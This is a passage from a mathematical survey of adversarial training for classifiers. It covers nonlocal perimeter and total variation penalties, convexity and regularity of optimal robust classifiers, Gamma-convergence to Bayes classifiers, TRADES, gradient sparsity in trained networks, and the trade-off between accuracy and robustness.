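| One switch at 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.150 |

Adversarial training penalizes three switches more than one, whereas ordinary training does not. However, the adversarial risk is the same for a switch at 0.9 as for one at 0.75, even though the switch at 0.75 makes more errors on clean data. Moving the switch out of the overlap turns inputs that an attacker could flip into inputs that are misclassified without an attack, and the adversarial risk counts both equally.

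No classifier has an adversarial risk below 0.15 here. Each class-0 input between 0.7 and 1 can be paired with the class-1 input just under 0.1 to its right. The attacker can move both inputs to the midpoint between them, where the classifier gives only one answer and so must be wrong about one of them. The pairs contain 0.15 of the data from each class, so any classifier is wrong on at least 0.15 of the data under attack. Bungert and colleagues describe the general version of this argument, in which the lowest adversarial risk comes from an optimal transport problem that matches inputs of opposite classes less than about 2ε apart. For a finite dataset, this problem can be solved with a finite computation, without searching over the infinitely many possible classifiers.

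### From regions to real-valued outputs

Networks output probabilities, so the penalty needs a version for a function f with values between 0 and 1. Let max f and min f be the largest and smallest values of f within distance ε of x. The nonlocal total variation is

TV_ε(f) = (1/ε) ∫ (max f − f(x)) ρ₀(x) dx + (1/ε) ∫ (f(x) − min f) ρ₁(x) dx.

For a class-0 input, TV_ε(f) measures how far an attacker can raise the output, and for a class-1 input, how far an attacker can lower it. Changes that move the output toward the correct label do not count. If f takes only the values 0 and 1, TV_ε(f) is the nonlocal perimeter of the region where f is 1.

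Bungert and colleagues prove that this quantity obeys a coarea formula like that of ordinary total variation. TV_ε(f) is the integral, over all thresholds t, of the nonlocal perimeter of the region where f is at least t. In the example above, suppose f rises linearly from 0 at 0.8 to 1 at 1.0. Every threshold between 0 and 1 gives a classifier that switches once, in the overlap, and each has a nonlocal perimeter of 1. The ramp therefore has a nonlocal total variation of 1, the same as a sudden jump at 0.9.

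The search for the best robust classifier now has a convex version, which is to minimise

average of |f(x) − y| + ε TV_ε(f)

over all functions f between 0 and 1, where y is the label. The first term is an L1 distance between outputs and labels, hence the name "L1 plus total variation". Convexity means that the average of two solutions is also a solution and that there are no false local minima.

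The minimum stays the same when f can take intermediate values like 0.4, although allowing such values usually makes a problem easier and lowers its minimum. Both terms of the objective are averages over thresholds, so the objective for f is the average adversarial risk of the classifiers obtained by cutting f at each threshold between 0 and 1. This average cannot be lower than the smallest of those risks, so f cannot do better than the best yes-or-no classifier. If f is a minimiser, almost every threshold turns it into an optimal yes-or-no classifier.

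The objective has the same structure as the 1992 denoising model's. If the two classes do not overlap, the clean risk is the probability that a data point falls where A differs from the true region of class 1. Robust classification then amounts to smoothing a black-and-white shape, and the data density determines where the smoothing matters.

The problem is convex in the function f, but not in the weights of a network that represents f. Solving it directly would require finding the value of f at every point of a grid over the input space, which is feasible in two dimensions but not in 3,072.

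### What the optimal classifiers look like

The existence of a best robust classifier requires proof. Adding one isolated point to A leaves the clean risk unchanged but makes every class-0 input within ε of that point vulnerable to attack. A sequence of better and better classifiers might also alternate between 0 and 1 on finer and finer scales without converging to a fixed region. Bungert and colleagues allow the limit of such a sequence to take intermediate values, show that the convex objective does not jump upwards in the limit, and then threshold the limit to get a classifier. Finally, they correct this classifier on a set of probability zero to remove stray points.

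The proof uses a reference measure for the attack, which determines which sets are small enough to ignore. This measure must cover everything within ε of the data, not only the data. Suppose the data consist of one class-0 point at −1 and one class-1 point at 1, and ε is 1.5. An attacker can move both points to 0, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least one half. If the attacker could move points only to where data already exist, neither point could move and the risk could be zero.

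Solutions are rarely unique. The adversarial risk is submodular, meaning that for any two regions A and B, the risks of their union and intersection add up to no more than the risks of A and B. If A and B are both optimal, their union and intersection must therefore be optimal too. Repeating this argument gives a largest and a smallest solution, up to sets of reference measure zero. In the example with overlapping classes, the largest solution assigns label 1 from 0.75 upwards and the smallest from 1.05 upwards. Some regions between these two are not optimal, such as the one given by the classifier with three switches.

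Two operations make a solution more regular. Opening removes from A every point that lies in no ball of radius ε contained in A, which eliminates thin spikes and small islands. Closing does the same to A^c. Opening cannot raise the adversarial risk for class 1, because the class-1 inputs in the removed parts were all less than ε from the boundary, so an attacker could already change their classification. Removing those parts also cannot raise the risk for class 0. The same argument applies to closing with the classes exchanged. Any region between the opening and the closing of a solution is also a solution.

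Bungert and colleagues use this freedom to fit a smooth boundary between the two. For Euclidean distance, they prove that some solution has a boundary without corners, whose direction changes by at most a constant times d^(1/3) over a short distance d. This holds for every data distribution, even when the best classifier without an attacker has a ragged boundary. They do not claim that 1/3 is the best possible exponent.

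The theorem guarantees that at least one of the many solutions is smooth, but training might find a rougher one. In a simple example, four data points sit at the corners of a square with sides 2ε, and diagonally opposite corners share a label. Any region that contains the ε-balls around one pair and avoids those around the other has zero adversarial risk. Its boundary can take any shape in the gaps between the balls. For ℓ∞ attacks, the balls are cubes, so a solution that is regular in the theorem's sense can still have corners.

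### Cross-entropy and other losses

Networks usually train with cross-entropy, not with 0-1 loss. One can still subtract the clean loss from the adversarial loss and call the remainder a penalty. For a class-1 input, the remainder is

log f(x) − min log f,

so the penalty now measures variation in the logarithm of the output. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 both add 0.4 to the nonlocal total variation. With cross-entropy they add 0.59 and 1.61. Like the loss-gradient penalty, this one therefore puts extra weight on badly classified inputs. The penalty can also become infinite, and averaging over thresholds no longer reproduces the objective. A yes-or-no classifier with even one error has infinite cross-entropy, so the convex problem and the search over regions are no longer equivalent.

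Siethoff (2025), in *Existence of Solutions and Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training*, studies two ways to bring in other losses. One keeps TV_ε exactly as it is and changes only the term that fits the data:

average of ℓ(f(x), y) + ε TV_ε(f).

Siethoff proves that this objective has a minimiser whenever the loss is continuous and convex in the output, as cross-entropy and squared error are. However, minimising it differs from adversarial training with the same loss. Suppose a class-1 input has output 0.9 and an attacker can lower it to 0.01. With cross-entropy, adversarial training gives this input a loss of 4.61, while the mixed objective gives it 1.00, of which 0.11 is for the fit and 0.89 for the change in output. Because no output can change by more than 1, a few very vulnerable inputs cannot dominate the penalty.

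The other way is to keep the original adversarial problem, which uses the worst loss within the budget. Here Siethoff also requires the loss to rise steadily as the output moves away from the correct label. For any such loss, the attacker does best by lowering the output as far as possible for class 1 and raising it as far as possible for class 0. The adversarial loss of a class-1 input is therefore ℓ(min f, 1). Changing the loss removes the simple perimeter interpretation, but Siethoff proves that this problem also has a minimiser.

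### More than two classes

With M classes, the network outputs a vector of probabilities f₁ to f_M that add up to 1. Siethoff uses the penalty

(1/ε) Σᵢ ∫ (fᵢ(x) − min fᵢ) ρᵢ(x) dx,

where ρᵢ is the density of class i. Each input contributes only the amount by which an attacker can lower the probability of its own class. For yes-or-no answers with 0-1 loss, the identity carries over: the adversarial risk is the clean risk plus the share of correctly classified inputs within ε of a different answer. Siethoff also extends the existence proof for the mixed objective to this case.

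With two classes, a classifier's probabilities can be replaced by definite answers without raising its adversarial risk, but with three classes this can fail. For example, suppose three equally common inputs, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides 1.8ε. An attacker can move any two of them to a common point, so a classifier that gives definite answers can protect at most one, and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. But no point is within ε of all three inputs. A classifier that gives probabilities can therefore assign ½ to each of the two classes that can reach a given point, which keeps the correct class's probability at ½ or above under any attack. With the loss 1 − fᵢ, its adversarial risk is ½, and replacing its probabilities by definite answers raises the risk to at least 2/3.

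The notions of smallest and largest solution also depend on having two classes. Enlarging the region of one class shrinks the others, and with three classes there is more than one way to divide what remains.

### What changes when the classifier is a network

The identity holds for each classifier separately, so it holds for a two-class network of any size. The results about optimal classifiers, however, assume that the search covers every possible region. A given architecture may be able to represent two regions but not their union. Averaging two networks' outputs may likewise require a larger network, so convexity is lost. There may also be no best set of weights. Bungert and colleagues suggest choosing models that approximate regions with regular boundaries well, but leave the algorithms to later work.

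Training also replaces the best attack with an approximate one. The clean risk on a batch of images is easy to compute, so the approximation introduces error only in the penalty. If the attack misses adversarial examples, training underestimates the network's nonlocal perimeter. In the extreme case where one-step adversarial training collapses, the penalty computed with FGSM almost disappears, while the true penalty becomes nearly as large as the clean accuracy.

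### Ignoring rare attacks

The worst-case penalty counts an input as exposed even if only a tiny fraction of the points around it are misclassified. In 2022 Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed probabilistically robust learning, which tolerates an error if fewer than a chosen share of random changes within the budget cause it. But if a misclassified input is in the middle of a small pocket, most random changes move it out, so this rule counts it as correct. The robust risk can then be lower than the clean risk, which makes the corresponding perimeter negative. A 2023 paper by Bungert, García Trillos and others corrected this by always counting errors on unmodified inputs and applying the tolerance only to inputs that the classifier gets right.

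Bungert and colleagues had already described a related model without a fixed tolerance. The model draws one random change for each input, and the attacker either accepts it or leaves the input alone. The penalty is then the average probability that a random change turns a right answer into a wrong one.

The table compares these rules on the example with overlapping classes, using random changes spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 and a tolerance of 10%. The last column shows how much the risk rises if the classifier also outputs 1 on an interval of width 0.008 around 0.4, deep inside class 0.

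| Rule for counting errors | Risk with one switch at 0.9 | Rise due to the pocket |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.100 | 0.004 |
| Worst change within the budget | 0.150 | 0.054 |
| 10% tolerance, original rule | 0.140 | 0 |
| 10% tolerance, corrected rule | 0.140 | 0.004 |
| One random change that the attacker may reject | 0.113 | 0.008 |

Probabilistic rules hardly penalise the small regions that a gradient attack can find, so they are better suited to applications with random changes, such as sensor noise, than to those with deliberate attacks.

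The model with one random proposal also gives graph total variation, a weighted sum of output differences between nearby data points, if both classes have the same distribution and every random change leads to another data point. An attacker who can only move from one training image to another is very weak, as the example with points at −1 and 1 showed. The graph penalty of Li and colleagues, which gave little protection against PGD, is even further from this model because it links images by label rather than by distance.

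### The dual form and its use in training

The maximum inside the penalty complicates gradient-based training. If two attacks on an image are equally harmful, the worst-case loss has a kink, with no single gradient to follow. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, point out that differentiating through the attack is classically justified only when the worst point is unique, which they consider too strong an assumption for most real problems.

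Their solution is to let the attacker choose at random. For each input x, the attacker picks a probability distribution over the points within ε of x, and the penalty uses the average output under that distribution. An average cannot exceed the maximum, and it equals the maximum if the attacker always picks a worst point. The nonlocal total variation is therefore the largest value, over all such random attacks, of

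(1/ε) ∫ (E₀f − f(x)) ρ₀(x) dx + (1/ε) ∫ (f(x) − E₁f) ρ₁(x) dx,

where E₀f and E₁f are the average outputs after an attack on a class-0 and a class-1 input at x. For a fixed random attack, this expression is linear in f and has no kinks. The random attacks play the role that the vector fields φ have in the general definition of ordinary total variation, and a nonlocal divergence compares how much probability leaves each place with how much arrives there.

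The dual form also yields the subgradients, which replace the gradient at a kink. Adding the clean risk under the loss |f(x) − y| cancels the terms at the original inputs and leaves the density of attacked class-0 inputs minus the density of attacked class-1 inputs. To reduce the objective, training should lower the output where the attack moves class-0 inputs and raise it where the attack moves class-1 inputs, as adversarial training does when it updates a network on attacked images. If several attacks tie, any mixture of them gives a valid subgradient.

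Bungert and Schmitt prove this description for continuous functions on a compact space, where a best random attack always exists. For functions with jumps, they obtain subgradients only as limits. In that larger setting, even a continuous function may have no best random attack. If its output peaks at a single point, the best attack from anywhere within reach would have to move there, but no ordinary density can concentrate probability on one point.

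In image denoising, the corresponding dual form led to primal–dual algorithms, which alternately update the image and the vector field and provably converge. Bungert and Schmitt call a similar algorithm for adversarial training the natural next step but do not construct one. Such an algorithm could exploit convexity in f, but for a deep network the problem would remain nonconvex in the weights.

### How TRADES differs

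TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from the same split of the adversarial risk. Its "boundary error" is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can flip. For two classes and 0-1 loss, this error is exactly ε Per_ε(A). In the example, it is 0.05 with one switch and 0.15 with three.

The 0-1 loss gives no useful gradients, so TRADES trains with a substitute:

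cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β × max over x′ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)).

Here p(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities, x′ ranges over the points within the attack budget, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Like the nonlocal total variation, the second term measures the largest change in the predictions anywhere within the budget, so it can be large even if the predictions barely change very close to the image.

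But the second term in TRADES compares the attacked output with the original output, without using the label, so it penalises changes in both directions. Suppose the network gives a class-1 input a probability of 0.3 for class 1, and moving the input can raise this to 0.6 but not lower it. The nonlocal total variation adds nothing for this input because no change makes the answer worse. TRADES adds a divergence of 0.18, even though the change would correct the network's mistake.

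TRADES also penalizes large changes disproportionately. The divergence is 0.020 when the output moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.087 when it moves from 0.5 to 0.7, more than four times as much for twice the change. For small changes the divergence is roughly quadratic, so in this respect TRADES resembles Tikhonov regularization more than total variation. It penalizes an abrupt change more than a gradual one, while the nonlocal total variation was the same for the ramp and the jump.

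Finally, β lets the user set the weight of the penalty without changing the attack budget. In Bungert and colleagues' identity, the boundary error always has weight 1, because an input whose predicted label an attacker can flip counts as much as one that is already misclassified. With a larger weight, the trained network gets fewer clean images right, but its remaining correct answers are harder to flip.

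## Which classifiers the nonlocal penalty selects, in theory and in trained networks

For a fixed attack budget ε, adversarial training can have many equally good solutions, some with rougher boundaries than others. Under suitable conditions, as ε shrinks towards zero, the solutions approach a Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on unmodified data. If there are several Bayes classifiers, the solutions approach one with the shortest weighted boundary. Lunk and colleagues extend this result to networks with one hidden layer. They also train networks with an explicit penalty on the nonlocal total variation, which measures the largest harmful change in the output within the attack budget.

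### What Gamma-convergence means

The nonlocal perimeter Per_ε measures strips of width ε along the boundary, while the weighted length measures the boundary itself. Bungert and Stinson connect the two using Gamma-convergence, which guarantees that regions with the smallest nonlocal perimeter approach regions with the smallest weighted length as ε tends to zero. It does not require the two quantities to agree for each fixed region.

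Two regions count as close if they differ only on a small volume of inputs. Per_ε Gamma-converges to a limit Per if two conditions hold for every region A:

1. Whenever regions A_ε approach A as ε shrinks, the values Per_ε(A_ε) do not end up below Per(A).
2. For at least one such sequence, known as a recovery sequence, these values approach Per(A).

Suppose that A_ε has the lowest cost for each ε and that these regions converge to A. By condition 1, the limit cost of A is no higher than the limit inferior of the costs of A_ε. For any competitor B, each A_ε costs no more than the corresponding region in a recovery sequence for B, and the costs along that sequence converge to the limit cost of B. So no region has a lower limit cost than A. The argument also requires the minimisers to converge, at least along a subsequence. Bungert and Stinson prove separately that any sequence of regions with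 bounded nonlocal perimeters has a subsequence that converges to a region with finite perimeter.

In the earlier example, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and class 1 lies to the left of zero. This example shows why the second condition allows A_ε to differ from A. A boundary at zero has a nonlocal perimeter of 1 for every ε. Moving the boundary slightly more than ε to the right lowers the nonlocal perimeter to ½, because the strip on its left then contains only inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. As ε shrinks, the shifted boundary approaches zero, so the limit perimeter of the boundary at zero is ½, its weighted length.

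Bungert and Stinson describe this shift as a pre-emptive move that reduces the harm from an attack. By their own figures, it has no net benefit, because it lowers the perimeter term by ε/2 but misclassifies at least ε/2 of the inputs without any attack.

### The Bayes classifier with the shortest boundary

The adversarial risk is R(A) + ε Per_ε(A), where R(A) is the error without an attack. The perimeter term vanishes as ε goes to zero, so a direct comparison of risks shows only that the solutions approach some Bayes classifier. Bungert and Stinson therefore subtract the lowest possible error R* and divide by ε:

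(R(A) − R*) / ε + Per_ε(A).

This expression has the same minimisers as the adversarial risk. But the contribution of any fixed excess error now grows without limit as ε shrinks, so only Bayes classifiers can be optimal in the limit, and they differ only in their perimeter. The theorem states that any sequence of exact solutions with ε going to zero has a subsequence that converges to a Bayes classifier with the smallest limit perimeter. Rachel Morris and Ryan Murray later worked out how fast the solutions converge.

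The perimeter affects a Bayes classifier's label only where the two classes are equally likely, because the data determine the label everywhere else. The result therefore explains how adversarial training with a very small budget assigns labels where the classes are tied, but it gives little information about budgets large enough to change the labels elsewhere.

The theorem also requires that some shortest Bayes classifier have a recovery sequence that differs from it on a volume that shrinks faster than ε. A smooth boundary and continuous class densities are enough, because the classifier can then serve as its own recovery sequence. If the densities are discontinuous, this condition can fail, and the theorem's conclusion can then fail too.

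An example from the same paper shows this. Inputs lie between −2 and 2. Both classes have density 2/16 between −1 and 1. Only class 0 occurs to the left, with density 3/16, and only class 1 to the right, with density 5/16. Any classifier that switches once from class 0 to class 1, at a point between −1 and 1, has the lowest possible error, 0.25. Bungert and Stinson calculate a limit perimeter of 3/16 for a switch at −1 and 4/16 for any other, so the switch at −1 gives the shortest Bayes classifier. But for a small positive ε, the adversarial risk is 0.25 + 5ε/16 with a switch at −1 and only 0.25 + 4ε/16 with a switch at 0. Moving the switch to −1 − ε achieves the perimeter of 3/16, but the extra errors raise the risk to 0.25 + 6ε/16. A switch at 0 therefore minimizes the adversarial risk for every small ε, and this solution does not approach the shortest Bayes classifier as ε shrinks. The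 theorem is better suited to classes that blend gradually into each other than to classes with sharp edges.

### Boundaries that shorten themselves

A boundary can also shorten itself gradually. Under mean curvature flow, each point of a surface moves at a speed equal to the curvature there, so bulges flatten and small islands shrink. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, show that a modified form of adversarial training follows such a flow. García Trillos and Murray had earlier found the connection for short times. The modified scheme works in rounds:

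1. Start with the region A₀ that a Bayes classifier labels 1.
2. Find the next region by minimising its nonlocal perimeter plus a charge for every input whose label changes. The charge is the input's distance from the old boundary divided by ε, weighted by the data density.
3. Repeat, counting each round as a time step of length ε.

Relabelling an input close to the old boundary incurs only a small penalty, so the boundary moves a short way in each round. Without the distance weight, a smooth boundary would not move at all when ε is small. For images, where exact distances would take too much computation, Bungert, Laux and Stinson suggest estimating them with an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the class.

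A round can have several solutions, and a relative of the 1992 denoising model selects one. In place of the noisy image, it uses the signed distance to the old boundary, which is positive inside the region and negative outside. Minimising the squared difference from this distance plus the nonlocal total variation gives a smoother function, and the new region is where that function is positive.

As ε goes to zero, the boundary moves inwards at the speed

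V = H − ∇log ρ · ν,

where H is the mean curvature, ρ is the data density and ν is the direction pointing into the region at right angles to the boundary. If the data are spread evenly in two dimensions, a circle of radius r shrinks at speed 1/r. A circle of radius 0.1 therefore vanishes at time 0.005 and a circle of radius 1 at time 0.5. Small islands disappear first, although they add little to the total length of the boundary. The density term pushes the boundary towards places with fewer data. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, a flat boundary at distance 1 from the centre moves outwards at speed 1.

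The class labels affect this limit only through the starting region. Each later round compares the new region with the previous one rather than with the labels, so a long run can move far from the Bayes classifier and even erase a region that the data support. The flow shows which way the perimeter pushes a boundary, but not where ordinary adversarial training ends. The proof covers only smooth starting regions inside a bounded convex domain, and only until the flow first becomes singular, for instance when a region vanishes or splits in two.

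### The objective for networks

These results concern exact solutions among all possible regions, with full knowledge of the data distribution. Lunk and colleagues replace the regions by networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and the distribution by n training examples. Their objective is

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ε TV_ε,n(f) + λ × ½ Σⱼ (aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²).

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The last is weight decay, where wⱼ are the weights into neuron j and aⱼ is the weight out of it. The sampled nonlocal total variation is

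TV_ε,n(f) = (1/(εn)) × [ sum over class 0 of (max f − f(xᵢ)) + sum over class 1 of (f(xᵢ) − min f) ],

with the maximum and minimum taken within the attack budget around xᵢ. The ε in front of the penalty cancels the 1/ε inside it, so each example simply adds the largest harmful change in its output.

With cross-entropy, f is the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Suppose a class-1 example has score 3 and an attack can lower it to 1. Its loss is 0.31 under adversarial training and 2.05 under the penalised objective, which adds the change in score (2) to the ordinary loss (0.05). If the scores are 10 and 8, the adversarial loss is only 0.0003, but the penalised loss is still 2.00. The penalty therefore stays just as large on confident predictions, where penalties on the loss gradient shrink. Cross-entropy never rises by more than the score falls, so without weight decay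 the penalised objective is an upper bound on the adversarial training loss.

Computing the penalty requires searching within the attack budget around each training example for the highest score if the example is in class 0 and the lowest if it is in class 1. With two classes, the point with the worst score also has the highest cross-entropy loss, so this is the same search as in adversarial training, and PGD can do it. Lunk and colleagues specify PGD for their test attacks but not for the search during training.

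### What the theorem for networks proves

Lunk and colleagues let the number of examples and neurons grow while ε and λ shrink, subject to three conditions:

- (log n)^(3/2) / (ε√n) goes to zero;
- 1 / (ε√m) goes to zero;
- λ/ε approaches a positive, finite number α.

The networks with the lowest objective then have a subsequence that converges to a function f with the lowest possible average loss. Among all such functions, f minimises

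∫ ‖∇f(x)‖* ρ(x) dx + α [f],

where [f] is the smallest weight decay penalty of any network, possibly infinitely wide, that produces f. The integral is the density-weighted total variation, with the gradient measured in the dual norm of the attack.

The first two conditions arise because the proof, like that of Bungert and Stinson, divides the objective by ε. This magnifies the error from a finite sample, which is of order 1/√n apart from the logarithm, and the error from a finite network, which is of order 1/√m, so the budget must shrink more slowly than both. Weight decay keeps the weights bounded, which ensures that the trained networks have a limit.

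Neither rate depends on the number of pixels, because weight decay restricts the functions the network can produce. Without such a restriction, the sample has to fill the input space. Bungert and Stinson also treat attacks that can only move from one data point to another, for which the mismatch between sample and distribution is of order (log n / n)^(1/d) in d dimensions. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, this expression equals 0.997, so even a sample of that size hardly reduces the mismatch.

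The theorem is still far from describing practical training. For example, under the permitted choice m = n and λ = ε = n^(−1/3), the first quantity should be near zero, but it is about 5 with a million examples and falls below 1 only beyond ten trillion. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best weights, or comes close enough that the remaining gap shrinks faster than ε.

In the theorem's limit, the penalty can affect which classifier is selected only if more than one function minimizes the average loss. With cross-entropy, the only minimizer is the logarithm of the odds of class 1, so the penalty can affect the decision boundary only in networks trained on finite data. With the loss |f(x) − y|, every output between 0 and 1 is equally good where the classes are equally likely, so the penalty can affect which output is selected there. But ReLU networks and the limits that the theorem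 allows are continuous. They can reach the lowest loss only if the regions where class 0 and class 1 are more likely are separated by a band where the classes are equally likely, which is rare in real data.

### Why ℓ∞ attacks favour sparse gradients

A saliency map shows how strongly a network's output depends on each pixel, usually by plotting the size of the input gradient. Researchers had noticed that adversarially trained networks give cleaner maps, with large values on fewer pixels, and Lunk and colleagues wanted to explain why.

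For an ℓ∞ attack the dual norm is ℓ1, so the limit penalises the average sum of absolute gradient entries. Among gradients of the same Euclidean length, this sum is smallest when only one entry is nonzero and largest when all entries have the same magnitude, so the penalty favours gradients with a few large entries. For nonlinear networks, Lunk and colleagues expect two kinds of sparsity: the gradient is zero at many inputs, and it has only a few large entries at inputs near the boundary.

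The same duality lets a designer choose the structure of the gradient. In *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong (2024) chooses the attack norm so that the corresponding penalty produces sparse patterns in the saliency map.

### Total variation as a training method

Lunk and colleagues train networks with the penalty itself only in their two small experiments. The experiments on deep networks use adversarial training.

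| Data | Network | Total-variation penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | One hidden layer, 2,000 neurons | Yes | Yes |
| Frogs and ships from CIFAR-10 | One hidden layer, 4,096 neurons | Yes | Yes |
| All of CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | No | Yes |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | No | Yes |

In the first experiment, 1,000 points lie in a square from −1 to 1 in both directions. In an inner square with sides of length 1, each point is equally likely to belong to either class. Outside it, 90% of the points to the right and below belong to class 1, compared with 10% of those to the left and above. No classifier can exceed 80% accuracy, since the best possible accuracy is 50% in the inner square, which makes up a quarter of the area, and 90% elsewhere. A Bayes classifier can draw any boundary through the inner square, so the training method can influence the boundary there.

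With ε = 0.24 and λ = 0.0024, the networks compared as follows:

- Ordinary training had the highest clean accuracy, but every attack harmed it most.
- The total-variation penalty gave better clean accuracy than adversarial training. It also did better under the ℓ2 attack and under small ℓ∞ attacks.
- Adversarial training did slightly better under larger ℓ∞ attacks.

This fits the objectives, since adversarial training counts only the loss at the attacked point, whereas the penalised objective also includes the loss at the original point. But Lunk and colleagues test a single value of ε, and a different ε or penalty weight might change the result. Their ε of 0.24 is nearly a quarter of the inner square's side, so the theory for vanishing ε does not directly explain the result.

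Like the total-variation penalty, adversarial training produced a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes. When Lunk and colleagues used ℓ2 attacks in training instead, both methods gave roughly diagonal boundaries. The geometry of the inner square partly explains this, because its boundary has to run from the lower left corner to the upper right. A diagonal has length 1.41 and a path along two sides has length 2, so the ℓ2 version favours the diagonal. With the ℓ1 weighting for ℓ∞ attacks, both have length 2, so the total variation allows stretches parallel to the axes but doesn't require them.

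Lunk and colleagues also varied the number of points n from 100 to 10,000, with ε = 2.5 n^(−1/3) and λ = 0.01ε. Accuracy approached 80% both with the penalty and with ordinary training. The total variation plus α times the weight decay term was orders of magnitude smaller with the penalty than with ordinary training. This sum rose slightly as n grew, probably because the networks were still fitting finer details of the best classifier.

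### Frogs and ships

The second experiment uses 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and ships, with ε = 0.0587. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 15/255, nearly twice the usual budget. Lunk and colleagues compared ordinary training, ordinary training with weight decay, the total-variation penalty, and adversarial training. Networks trained with the penalty or adversarial training were clearly more robust to the tested attacks than the other two. The penalty and adversarial training gave similar results, with the penalty slightly ahead.

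They measured gradient sparsity with the Hoyer index,

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1),

for a gradient g with d entries. The index is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. Rescaling the gradient does not change it.

| Training | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without weight decay | About 0.12 |
| Total-variation penalty | 0.22 |
| Adversarial training | 0.20 |

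The order agrees with the theory, but the effect is modest. A vector of 3,072 independent normal random numbers has a Hoyer index of about 0.21, so the robust networks' gradients are about as sparse as random noise. Raising the index from 0.12 to 0.22 lowers the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm by only 11%, and to first order that ratio determines how much harm an ℓ∞ attack does for a given gradient length. Most of the added robustness must therefore come from something else, such as smaller gradients.

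### Deep networks and the limits of the evidence

Lunk and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet18 networks with several budgets and five random seeds, keeping weight decay fixed. Even at small budgets, where clean accuracy was close to that of ordinary training, the gradients had a much lower ℓ1 norm and more entries near zero. The ImageNet networks, which other researchers had trained, showed the same pattern. Very few gradient entries were exactly zero, so "sparse" here means that most entries are tiny.

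Two control experiments support the role of the ℓ∞ norm. Increasing weight decay in ordinary training did not make the network robust and hardly changed the Hoyer index. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks changed the gradient's ℓ1 norm and improved robustness, but the Hoyer index stayed level or fell as the attack budget grew. Both controls used ResNet18, so the link between norm and sparsity seems to extend beyond the two-layer networks covered by the theorem. The controls do not show how the explicit penalty would perform in a deep network.

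The theory also requires the weight decay coefficient λ to be of the same order as ε. If λ shrinks more slowly than ε, weight decay dominates and the total variation drops out of the limit. If λ shrinks faster, the limit may include functions with jumps, which are harder for networks to approximate. Lunk and colleagues expect that ε would then need to depend on the dimension. They think the results will extend to problems with several classes and to deep residual networks, but have not proved either.

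All reported attacks on networks trained with the penalty use PGD. Lunk and colleagues ran neither AutoAttack nor any gradient-free attack, so gradient masking could account for part of the measured robustness. The penalty's narrow lead over adversarial training on frogs and ships is especially uncertain, because a small difference in how well PGD works on the two networks could reverse it.

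## The cost in clean accuracy

On Lunk and colleagues' two-dimensional data, ordinary training gave higher clean accuracy than either the total-variation penalty or adversarial training. Robust image classifiers also make more errors on unmodified images than ordinary ones do. Theorists have proved that for some data distributions every robust classifier must lose accuracy, while for others only classifiers that are too simple do. These proofs don't establish whether the loss is unavoidable for photographs, where the evidence for it comes from measurements.

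### A problem where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1, and the strong feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

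With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time, but the average of all 900 does 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can shift each weak feature by 0.2 against the label, so that its mean becomes −0.1y. The average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, because the attacker would have to shift that feature by at least 1 to change its sign.

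No combination of the features avoids the conflict. After the attack, an input from class +1 with a correct strong feature follows the same distribution as an unmodified input from class −1 with a wrong strong feature. Unmodified inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy classifies at least four fifths of them correctly, so it must follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. It therefore misclassifies at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that have a correct strong feature. A clean error of δ limits robust accuracy to 19δ, which is 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy and 76% for one with 96%.

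The averaging classifier has a clean risk of 0.1% and a nonlocal perimeter penalty of 99.7%, while the classifier that uses the strong feature has a clean risk of 5% and no penalty. Adversarial training therefore gives up almost five points of clean accuracy, and more data would not change this, because the Bayes classifier is itself vulnerable. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also proves, for another family of distributions, that adversarial training leaves the clean error a fixed amount above the minimum even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

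Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same effect in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. An ordinarily trained classifier that used only the well-correlated pixels was also robust. Adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy and reduced its robustness.

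### Classifiers that are too simple

People seem to recognise images both accurately and robustly, which suggests that an accurate, robust classifier exists. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) therefore proposes that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the limited classifiers that researchers train. But Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore brittle features that machines use.

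In Nakkiran's first example, each of n inputs equals the label with probability 51% and its opposite with probability 49%. With 40,000 inputs, their sum averages about 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 200, so the sign of the sum is wrong about 0.003% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000 and reverse almost every answer.

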